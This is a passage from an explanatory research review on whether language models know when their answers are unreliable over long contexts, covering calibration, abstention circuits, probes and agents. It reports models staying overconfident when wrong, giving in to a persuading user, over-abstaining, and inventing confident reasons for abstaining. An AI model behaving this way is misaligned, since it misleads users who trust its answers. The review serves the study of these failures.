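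In the first case unreliability is 0 for every instruction, and in the second it is 100. Moving from one message to a conversation lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, so the models could mostly still do the tasks but did them much less consistently.

This result may not support confidence measures that ask a question several times and count how often the answers agree, because the researchers restarted the conversation for every try. If a lawyer repeats a question at the end of a bad conversation, each new answer comes from the same context, including the same early mistake, so the answers may well all agree.

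Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure of the model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report that a method aimed at this gap significantly reduces the loss. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) describes the evidence on conversation length itself as scant. The simulated user is also simplified, since it always eventually supplies everything the model needs. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse.

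Training can reduce the loss. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trains a model that sees an instruction in pieces to behave like a copy of itself that sees the whole instruction. With this method, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues say that even frontier models still did worse in May 2026 when instructions came in pieces. Queen and Zou class failures on multi-turn instructions as "weakened", meaning that the trend for current models still shows more than a fifth of the original effect.

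### What remains in late 2026

At 200,000 tokens, the lawyer's file would take up about a fifth of the context window in the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of a million tokens for Anthropic's November 2026 model. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

In *HELM Long Context*, which introduces a Stanford leaderboard, Mai and Attia (2025) warn that a model can accept a long input without using it well. Developers' announcements don't make it easy to tell how well a model uses long inputs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* have sections on cybersecurity and safety but none on long inputs.

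A useful score would have to come from more than lookup tasks. In one of the five tasks that Mai and Attia chose, the model has to pick out a particular request from several similar ones in a long conversation, and in another it has to write a summary. The choice of task matters because longer inputs can hurt performance more on some tasks than on others. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older model, across inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Its score fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on questions it could answer from one document, and from 71.2% to 63.2% on questions that required combining documents. The lawyer's question about one notice period is the easier kind, while "which of our suppliers can leave before March?" requires a clause from every contract in the file.

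The expired finding is about where a fact sits in the context, not about errors caused by similar clauses or by having to combine facts. Those errors have probably become less common too, since 39 of the 50 findings that Queen and Zou retested had expired or weakened. But the direct evidence on those errors comes from 2024 and 2025 models, and it doesn't measure how often Claude Fable 5.2 would misread a 300-page file.

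Fewer errors would help the lawyer, but the remaining ones would be harder to single out. For example, a warning signal might catch 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flag 10% of right ones. If the model gets 40% of 1,000 questions wrong, the signal flags 320 wrong answers and 60 right ones, and withholding them all is clearly worthwhile. If the model gets only 2% wrong, the same signal flags 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones. About six in seven abstentions would then withhold a right answer, so a model that seldom fails needs a much more accurate signal than one that fails often.

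## Whether models hold an internal signal that an answer is unreliable

Language models hold internal signals that differ between right and wrong answers, and between answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of these signals influence what a model says or does. Others are useful only to someone who can read the model's internal activity, which chat users can't do. Nearly all the evidence comes from short inputs, which are good conditions for detection, so it doesn't show whether the signals persist when the context is hundreds of pages long.

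### Predicting whether it knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) was an influential early attempt to find such a signal. Kadavath and colleagues had Anthropic's models answer questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was true. They used the probability the model assigned to "True", called P(True), as its confidence in the answer. The models judged an answer more accurately if they first saw several of their other attempts at the same question.

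The researchers also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They had the model answer each training question many times and used the share of correct answers as the prediction target. The trained models predicted their own success well on familiar kinds of question. On new kinds, their predictions were still somewhat informative but less well calibrated.

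The predicted chance of success rose, as it should, when the researchers added a relevant document or a hint towards the solution of a maths problem to the context. The prediction therefore depended on the context as well as on how familiar the topic was. But the lawyer needs a prediction that falls when 290 unhelpful pages are added. A model could learn to raise its prediction when given a relevant document without learning how much to lower it for irrelevant ones.

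### An assessment made before anyone asks

When the lawyer asks "How sure are you?", the model might work out its confidence then, or it might report an assessment it had already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They worked mainly with trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. The model saw a question and its own answer, then a line break, then a request to rate its confidence.

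A model's activity at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so its activity at the line break can reflect the answer but not the request for a rating. The researchers took the activity at the line break from a question with a low rating and inserted it at the same place in a question with a high one. The rating fell, although the question and the answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised the rating, and swaps between questions with similar ratings had no such effect. The activity at the line break evidently contained an assessment of the answer before the request for a rating appeared.

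Kumaran and colleagues also blocked parts of the model's attention while it wrote its confidence rating. With a short prompt, blocking attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking attention to the line break changed about 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break made no difference, possibly because the assessment had already spread to the words between the line break and the rating. The researchers regard the stored assessment as the main source of stated confidence in these tests, but not necessarily the only one.

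If the same thing happens with documents, asking the model how sure it is may not make it reread the file. The model would mostly report an assessment it made when it wrote "thirty days". A new question about the contract, such as "Which clause sets the notice period, and whose contract is it in?", would be more likely to make it reread the text. This is an inference, since the experiments used no documents and did not vary input length. The results did hold for two other models, including one that reasons before answering, and for maths and exam questions.

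The stored assessment contains more information than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while its activity at the line break explained 38%. But the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the average probability of the answer's tokens did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemma could catch its own mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, got 75.5% right, and afterwards judged whether each answer was correct. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. At these rates, it would flag about 78 of the 245 wrong answers in every 1,000, along with 15 of the 755 right ones. Withholding the flagged answers would lower the error rate among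 the rest from 24.5% to about 18% while withholding few right answers, but two-thirds of the errors would remain.

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers the researchers supplied, even plausible ones, than at rejecting its own. This fits the bias *Verification Mirage* found in models judging medical images. Another possible explanation is that the wrong answers a model gives are the ones it is most likely to judge correct.

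A probe on the activity at the line break predicted whether Gemma would accept or reject its answer, with an AUROC of 0.986. This score measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, not how well it detected errors. Gemma accepted most of its wrong answers, so a probe that matched its verdicts exactly would miss those errors too.

For the wrong answers that Gemma went on to change, a probe on the same activity could weakly predict whether the new answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.614. Stated confidence and token probabilities together scored 0.475, about the same as guessing. Gemma's activity therefore contained some information about which errors it could fix, beyond what its stated confidence and token probabilities provided.

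In smaller models, stated confidence can be nearly uninformative even when a useful internal signal exists. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier tests by Cacioli in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Probes of the models' internal activations on the same questions reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. A company running such a model on its own computers could use that signal, but a user who can only ask the model how sure it is could not.

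### Whether models act on their confidence

A model may have an internal signal that its answer is unreliable and still give that answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by giving GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four possible answers. In the first round the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice. In the second round the models could also decline. The researchers warned them in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe, although every question had a correct option.

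GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points more likely to decline to answer a question when its first-round confidence had been 10 points lower. A question's difficulty and subject predicted its choice much less well than confidence did. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

But declining did not help GPT-4o much. It declined to answer 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its right answers fell from 637 to 300 and its wrong answers from 363 to 134, so it lost 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones. The cautious wording of the prompt probably explains some of this. Even so, a model can base its abstentions on confidence and still abstain mostly on questions it would have got right.

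To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They computed the average difference in activity between questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer to declining and questions where that preference was weak. Adding or subtracting this difference moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%, while accuracy on the answered questions stayed between 53.7% and 59.2%.

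This shows that the pattern controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers had selected the questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to declining, so a pattern that meant only "decline" might have produced much the same result.

In a final test, the prompt told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The models declined more often at higher thresholds, but they did not apply the thresholds accurately. With the threshold at about 46%, GPT-4o still declined half the time when its measured confidence was 80%. Gemma largely ignored the first version of the instruction, declining less than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. A lawyer who writes "don't answer unless you're 90% sure" therefore can't assume that the model will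 apply that number. The analysis left out a fifth model, Llama 70B, because it had declined only 4% of questions in the second round.

Stated confidence also helped predict when all four models would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also looked for a hidden signal of correctness in Gemma's activity just before it answered, but found nothing that predicted abstention beyond the two confidence measures. Gemma's abstentions depended on its confidence, with no sign of separate access to whether its answer was right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches the related conclusion stated in its title.

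Abstention on a long file can therefore only be as good as the model's confidence judgements. If the extra 290 pages make "thirty days" wrong without making the model less sure, a model that abstains only when its confidence is low will answer just as readily. This study used only short questions, so it doesn't show whether long inputs have that effect. Researchers also disagree about how good models' confidence judgements are. The survey of metacognition by Liu and colleagues lists work, including papers by Cash and colleagues and by Sha and colleagues, that finds models still far from giving effective confidence judgements.

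### Questions that have no answer

Other studies use questions that nobody could answer from the information given. These are easier to build, because removing a key fact makes a question unanswerable for every model.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the moment before a model writes the first token of its reply. At that point every possible token has a score, called a logit, which the model then converts into a probability. The researchers sorted the tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and all the others. They then compared the highest score in each group:

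Δ = z_commit − z_abstain

If Δ is positive, the model's best answering token is more likely than its best abstaining one. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25 on a question with no known answer, which made the answering token about 26 times as likely. The sign of Δ matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

The tests covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The unanswerable questions were open-ended questions with no definite answer, questions about short passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Δ was usually lower on these than on answerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable ones.

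To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues broke Δ down into contributions from the model's components, meaning its attention heads and the processing blocks between them. They gave each component an adjustable dial and tuned the dials so that the model would answer the answerable questions and abstain on the rest. Then they applied pressure to turn every dial up in one run and down in another. The circuit consisted of the components whose dials resisted the pressure, typically about 5% of the total.

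Within the circuit, components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining acted mostly in the last fifth of the model and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. Making the abstaining components two or three times stronger didn't solve the problem. Across the range of moderate settings, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but false abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

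A small classifier trained on the separate contribution of each component in the circuit correctly decided whether the model should answer 81.4% of the time, compared with about 69% for the model itself. It also cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of classifier trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than the model. The model acts on the sum of the contributions, which evidently discards information about answerability that the model has already computed and the classifier can recover.

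Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the length of the input, and they did not study the lawyer's problem, a wrong answer to an answerable question. The circuit might help a model detect that no contract in the file sets a late-delivery penalty, but there is no evidence yet that it responds when the sixty-day clause is present and the model has selected the wrong clause.

Lim and colleagues looked for a single activity pattern shared by three kinds of abstention, using passages that lacked the answer, maths problems with no solution, and questions with false premises. For each kind, they subtracted the model's average activity on answerable questions from its average activity on unanswerable ones. This gave three patterns, or directions. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to extract the component the three shared most strongly.

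Adding this shared direction to the activity of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters made them abstain on 78% to 100% of questions they had been willing to answer. The rate was 88% to 93% on trivia questions, which were not used to find the direction. The direction only partly overlapped with the one for refusing harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 was asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, adding the abstention direction made it reply that there was no record of such a person, while adding the refusal direction made it reply that it couldn't provide that information. The two behaviours still affect each other, since subtracting the abstention direction also made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

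The answer to that question is Cleopatra, and the models had not declined to answer it before the researchers intervened. Afterward, they gave bad reasons for abstaining. Gemma 3 called it a trick question and asserted that neither man had children. A confident explanation of why a question has no answer is therefore not evidence that the model has detected a problem. Claude similarly replied that the chat history didn't give the gardening dates, but in that case the long context produced the false explanation, without any intervention on the model.

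### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Models that reason at length before they answer have more opportunity to notice that something is wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key fact. One problem asked for the value of an expression containing an undefined operation, ⊗. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know". In the main comparison, the models abstained correctly on 17% to 54% of the problems.

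In some failures, the model invented the missing fact and solved the resulting problem. In the others, it repeated itself until it reached the 10,000-token limit, often after remarking that the problem lacked information. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had repeated itself, it correctly answered "I don't know" at least once. It did so in a smaller share of the cases where it had invented a fact.

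At each interruption, they also asked the models to explain why the problem was unsolvable, and many of the explanations were correct. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models may not have noticed the flaw on their own. Being told that a problem has a flaw makes the flaw easier to find.

Better evidence comes from probes that Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end their accuracy was above 80% for most of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' confidence in "I don't know" was lower in the failed cases than in the successful ones. The researchers conclude that the models detected the problem but were not confident enough to act on it.

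They then built software that monitors this signal and steers the model towards abstaining when it is strong. For the weakest model, correct abstentions rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. So the signal was good enough to act on, but the model had been making little use of it on its own.

This evidence concerns a model's own reasoning about one short problem, though that reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. With a 300-page file, the model would have to notice a flaw in its own reading, and nothing in the text marks that flaw the way an undefined symbol does.

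### Estimating how much it has read

A model could allow for context degradation without detecting any particular mistake if it knew how much text it had read and how often it goes wrong at that length. But models are not very good at judging how much they have read. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, asked three models to estimate the number of tokens in each of 50 prompts of different lengths. The estimates got worse as the prompts got longer, and the models kept repeating certain figures, such as 6,200 and 10,400, which the researchers suspect they picked up in training. Claude 4.6 Sonnet tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the three.

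Telling the models the token count partway through the prompt helped considerably. A count given three-quarters of the way through helped more than one given after the first quarter, presumably because it left less text to estimate.

Underestimating the length would make the model overconfident. In the earlier exclusivity-clause example, a model that treated the long file as a short contract would report 98% confidence in a "no" when it should report only 71%. The software around the model can easily fix this error by supplying the exact count, as it already does for some Claude models. The model would still need its error rate at that length, and that rate wouldn't identify which answers were wrong.

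### Measures of "cognitive fatigue"

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, tried to measure degradation while it happens. They use "fatigue" as an analogy and don't suggest that models get tired. For each token that a model writes, their index combines three measurements:

FI = 0.40a + 0.35e + 0.25d

The first term, a, rises as the model's attention to the start of its prompt falls. The second, e, rises as the model's entropy moves above or below a "healthy" range of 3.8 to 5.0. The third, d, rises as the model's internal state drifts from where it was at the end of the prompt. The three terms and the index all range from 0 to 1.

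Most of the tests used OPT-2.7B, a small and very old model. Across 27,405 generated texts of up to 120 tokens, the index had correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 with how much the model repeated itself. On one set of questions, it identified the most repetitive quarter of outputs with an AUROC of about 0.98. Entropy alone scored 0.95, though, and repetitive text tends to have low entropy. Attention, which has the largest weight in the index, scored 0.31 on its own, which is worse than chance. Over the first 20 tokens, the correlations were only about 0.4, so the index gave limited early warning.

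The longest input tested, extended with neutral filler, was 1,446 tokens, or about two pages. At that length, attention to the start of the prompt was already close to zero from the first word of the answer, so the attention term would be near its maximum whether the answer was right or wrong.

The index would also penalise a short, confident answer for being confident. Suppose the model reads the lawyer's file correctly and gives "sixty" a probability of 0.9 and "thirty" 0.1. Its entropy is 0.33, far below the healthy range, so e is (3.8 − 0.33) / 3.8, or about 0.91. With a close to 1, the index is at least

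0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.91 ≈ 0.72

before drift adds anything. The proposed alarm switches on at 0.50, so it would go off for this correct answer. The index would be exactly the same if the two probabilities were reversed and the model wrote "thirty". Marwah and colleagues themselves claim only that the index detects repetitive text, and they expressly exclude factual errors and hallucinations.

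## Whether confidence falls when accuracy falls

If a 300-page file makes a model less accurate, its confidence should fall by about as much. The studies that come closest to testing this mostly found that confidence stays too high, and in one controlled experiment irrelevant text raised it. But different studies filled the context with different things, such as irrelevant text, messages from an argumentative user, search results or the model's own reasoning, and these don't all affect confidence in the same way.

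### Irrelevant text

Rodionov and colleagues placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before maths and science problems. The prompt labelled the plays "old data" and then gave the whole problem, so the model didn't need to look anything up in them. They tested five reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on 400 olympiad-level maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy with the plays | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens with the plays |
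|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Every model lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points of accuracy, and its reasoning was 14% to 51% shorter. When the researchers ran 30 of the problems 50 times each, accuracy dropped mainly on the medium and hard ones. Replacing the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs made almost no difference for the two models they tested this way.

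Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, one unrelated exchange earlier in the conversation cut Gemini's reasoning by 74% but its accuracy by only 0.9 points. On the same questions, the plays lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 78.3% to 57.6%.

Rodionov and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on an easier set of maths problems to find out what the models were leaving out. With the plays in its context, the model reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner, but the reasoning after that point, where a model would normally check its work, was 36% shorter. The researchers found no sign of confusion in the reasoning, which mentioned the plays only briefly, for instance by suggesting that a problem might come from *Coriolanus* before returning to the maths.

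The checks may have been missing because reasoning written with the plays in the context left less to check. The researchers ruled this out with a resampling test. They took the model's nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones. They varied the amount of irrelevant text before the problem but kept the problem and the earlier reasoning the same.

The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 irrelevant tokens, and 46% with 16,000. The share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share containing "alternatively" fell from 17% to 5%. When given only a problem about how many divisors 196 has, the model reached nine and started to check again. When 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the problem, it went straight to its final answer.

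The researchers measured confidence in almost the same way. They cut the last 64 tokens from the reasoning and inserted a request to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "no chance" to "almost certain" (a probability of 90% to 100%). Qwen3-32B wrote its reasoning after seeing only the problem. It then chose "almost certain" for that reasoning 62.0% of the time when it saw the problem alone and 90.4% of the time when 16,000 irrelevant tokens came first. The irrelevant tokens could not have made the same reasoning more likely to be right.

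In ordinary use, a model reasons and rates its reasoning in the same context. When Qwen3-32B did both with 16,000 tokens of the plays in its context, it gave its reasoning the top rating 85.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% when it did both without the plays. When the researchers removed the plays before asking it to rate the reasoning it had written with them, the figure was only 41.2%. So without the plays in context, the model was much less sure of the reasoning it had written with them than of the reasoning it had written without them. With the plays in context, it rated the two almost alike, giving the top rating 85.4% of the time to reasoning written with the plays and 90.4% of the time to reasoning written without them.

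These percentages make the change in confidence look larger than it was. The model nearly always chose one of the top two levels, so it mostly moved from "highly likely" (80% to 90%) to "almost certain". If each level is scored at its midpoint, average confidence rose from about 91% to 94%. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model typically answered 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose only from 85.9% to 90.4%. The effect was clearer when they interrupted the reasoning halfway, with the share of top ratings rising from 38.0% to 57.8%.

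Rodionov and colleagues found that one model's confidence moved slightly in the wrong direction when its context filled with irrelevant text. They did not compute an ECE or report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. They also measured confidence on a different model and easier problems than in their main accuracy test, so the two sets of results can't be combined into a calibration figure. The lawyer's file could have a different effect, because the Shakespeare text they used contains no rival answers to a maths problem. The file contains five notice periods, which might lower the model's confidence that "thirty days" is right.

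### Telling the model to check again

Telling models to check their work again helped only slightly while the plays were still in their context, which suggests that stopping their checks too soon is not the main problem. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that two models had written with the plays in context and added "Wait, let's check everything again." With the plays still present, Gemma's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 67.8% to 68.5%. When the researchers removed the plays before the second check, Gemma reached 71.8% and Qwen 69.3%. Gemma's score was close to the 72.7% it got on the problems alone, but Qwen's was still well below its 74.5%.

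This gives the lawyer a weak reason to start a new chat with only the relevant contract rather than ask "are you sure?" at the end of the old one. The reason is weak because, with 400 problems, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

Prompting the models for maximum effort had mixed results. gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more both with and without the plays, so the plays still halved its reasoning. Its accuracy with the plays fell slightly, from 64.0% to 61.8%. Gemma's accuracy with the plays rose by 3.9 points and Qwen's by 2.7, although Qwen's reasoning did not get longer.

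Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, restored the length of the reasoning but did not stop accuracy from falling. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on problems preceded by up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text or conversation. With 32,000 irrelevant tokens in front of the problem, the trained model wrote an average of 2,806 tokens of reasoning, compared with 2,869 without them. Its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with a fall from 94.5% to 91.4% before fine-tuning. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the trained model scored 89.8%, a larger drop than before fine-tuning. A lawyer who sees a model double-check its work at length therefore can't assume that the checks work as well as they would on a short contract.

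### A user who pushes back

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured how calibration changes during a conversation. They computed the ECE separately for each turn, because a single figure for whole conversations can hide a change. Each conversation began with a factual question. After each answer, a simulated user sent a randomly chosen message designed to persuade the model to change its answer, and kept sending messages until it did. The confidence score was an average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

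On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose from 6.43 points at the first turn to 26.41 at the second. The second-turn error was mostly overconfidence. Pooling the answers from all turns gave an ECE of 9.36, which would have made the problem look modest. Asking the model for its confidence gave a higher ECE at both turns, 21.96 and then 41.72. With P(True), the ECE rose from 22.87 to 32.47.

Averaged over question sets and methods, the ECE rose between the first and second turns by about 10 points for both Llama and Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 3 points for Gemma 2 9B. Llama also became more confident in some conversations where its answer went from right to wrong. These made up an average of 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

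The damage appears after a single reply from the user, so its cause is persuasion rather than length. A lawyer could produce it with a one-page contract by writing "I'm fairly sure it's thirty days". The experiment doesn't show that 290 pages of invoices would have the same effect. Later turns are also hard to compare with the first, because a conversation ends when the model gives in, leaving only the questions on which it has defended its answer so far.

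Zhang and colleagues also calculated how probable each answer would have been directly after the original question, without the rest of the conversation. Measured this way, Llama's ECE stayed between 7.0 and 9.4 points over five turns. So Llama had low confidence in the answers it gave under pressure when that pressure was removed from its context, much as Qwen3-32B rated its reasoning lower without the plays. The method worked less well for Qwen2.5, whose ECE no longer rose after the first turn but stayed above 20 points throughout.

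A software developer could use the same method for trivia, because the model needs only the question. With the lawyer's file, the method would still depend on choosing the right contract first.

The researchers' main remedy was a probe that reads Llama's internal activity, averaged over the input tokens. They grouped the training answers by turn and by the model's original confidence, then trained the probe to predict the share of right answers in each group rather than whether each answer was right. The probe reduced the expected calibration error at the second turn from 26.41 to 2.31 points. On two other sets of questions, a probe trained only on TriviaQA worked nearly as well as probes trained on those sets.

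This is good evidence that a developer can correct a shift in calibration after collecting marked answers from conversations where it occurs, but weaker evidence that the probe can pick out the wrong answers. A probe could achieve a low ECE largely by learning that answers given after an objection are right less often. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is harder to improve this way because it also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Over all turns, it improved only from 22.17 to 20.01, on a scale where 0 is perfect and giving every answer 50% confidence scores 25.

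Accumulated context can improve or worsen calibration, depending on what it contains. Developers often put many worked examples in a prompt to show the model what they want. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such examples led to miscalibration on classification tasks. They also cite studies in which text the model had written itself, such as reflection on its answer, improved calibration.

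### Agents partway through a task

*Last Step Matters* tested five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on hard research questions, letting them search the web and read pages. Each agent had a context window of 128,000 tokens and up to 80 tool calls, and the software did not compress the record of its earlier steps. The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

Halfway through a run, average confidence was 77%, compared with a 31% success rate, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 46 points. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 34 points. Both ECE figures equal average confidence minus the success rate, so confidence was too high in practically every confidence group.

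Confidence fell by 12 points as the context filled, perhaps because an agent has evidence by the end of a run of whether its search found anything. This is a simpler explanation than the agents having detected their own decline. Confidence also became better at separating runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. Its AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 after 90% of the run, then jumped to 0.85 at the final step.

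The model's last rating of its own work was easily its best, when it should have been the worst if a full context always ruined that judgement. This counts against the simplest version of the view that a full context also impairs the model as a judge. However, the study measured progress as a share of each run, not in tokens, and it can't show whether the final rating would have been even better in a shorter context.

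The researchers attribute the poor early ratings mainly to agents repeatedly changing direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. It started by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, then tried searching for the laureate instead. At the fourth step, it ran a search that combined the clues. Its confidence had dropped to 55%, but this search led to the right man, and its confidence rose to 95%. The early ratings applied to searches the agent later abandoned, so they had little bearing on the outcome.

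On the benchmark with the most changes of direction, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. The correlation between an agent's confidence and its eventual success was below 0.15 before its last change of direction, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

Agents on coding tasks changed direction less often, probably because their commands alter files and are harder to abandon. Their confidence was also more informative at the halfway point, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested.

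The study also compared two ways of using the ratings. One method made the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence fell below 80% during a run. The other let it finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, restarted the task with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting produced more correct answers on all three benchmarks. Part of the benefit may come from the fresh context, which the comparison doesn't separate from the benefit of using the rating at the end of the run.

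This suggests asking an agent that is searching the lawyer's file for a confidence rating after it has settled on a clause. A rating of 80% when it has opened ten of sixty documents would mostly reflect how promising the current folder looks.

### The model's own long reasoning

Studies of long reasoning seem to contradict each other. In some, confidence falls as the reasoning gets longer, and in others it rises.

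*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) let reasoning length vary freely and compared results across science questions. Longer reasoning was associated with both lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) stayed fairly level for reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly in the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It remained lower in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model whose confidence dropped more sharply as its reasoning got longer.

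Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned about the same questions by setting their effort to low, medium or high. On graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% compared with low effort and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose by much more. This makes sense if the model doesn't know the fact, because thinking for longer won't supply it.

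Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the model's average confidence. Raising the effort from low to high increased average confidence in these wrong answers by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

Two other papers add little evidence for their claim that reasoning causes overconfidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess how confident climate scientists were in statements from their reports. Its guesses were 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of reasoning. This measures agreement with the scientists' confidence, not whether the model knows when it is wrong. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) used 47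 trick questions, and the one small model it tested at several reasoning lengths was better calibrated with heavy reasoning (ECE 0.015) than with light reasoning (ECE 0.104).

Most of the apparent conflict between Zeng's and Mei's results arises because they made different comparisons. Zeng and colleagues compared different questions, and models reason longer about hard ones. Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning about the same question. A single model could produce both sets of results. Suppose a model reasons briefly about an easy question and reports 95% confidence. On hard questions it writes 12,000 tokens, reports 70% and is right half the time, so across questions, longer reasoning goes with lower confidence. At a higher effort setting, it writes 20,000 tokens on the same hard questions and reports 80%. If its accuracy on them rises from 50% to 65%, the gap between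 confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 15. If accuracy stays at 50%, the gap grows to 30.

Training a model to reason also has mixed effects. Zeng and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model tuned to follow instructions with a version of Qwen trained on long examples of reasoning. On competition maths, the reasoning version had an ECE of 0.240, compared with 0.752 for the instruction-tuned model, mainly because it got far more answers right. On SimpleQA its ECE was worse, at 0.702 compared with 0.623. The two models had similar accuracy across two sets of factual questions, but the instruction-tuned model left 2,492 questions unanswered and the reasoning version left 76. If looking up a clause is more like recalling a fact than solving a maths problem, a reasoning model may not be the safer choice for the lawyer.

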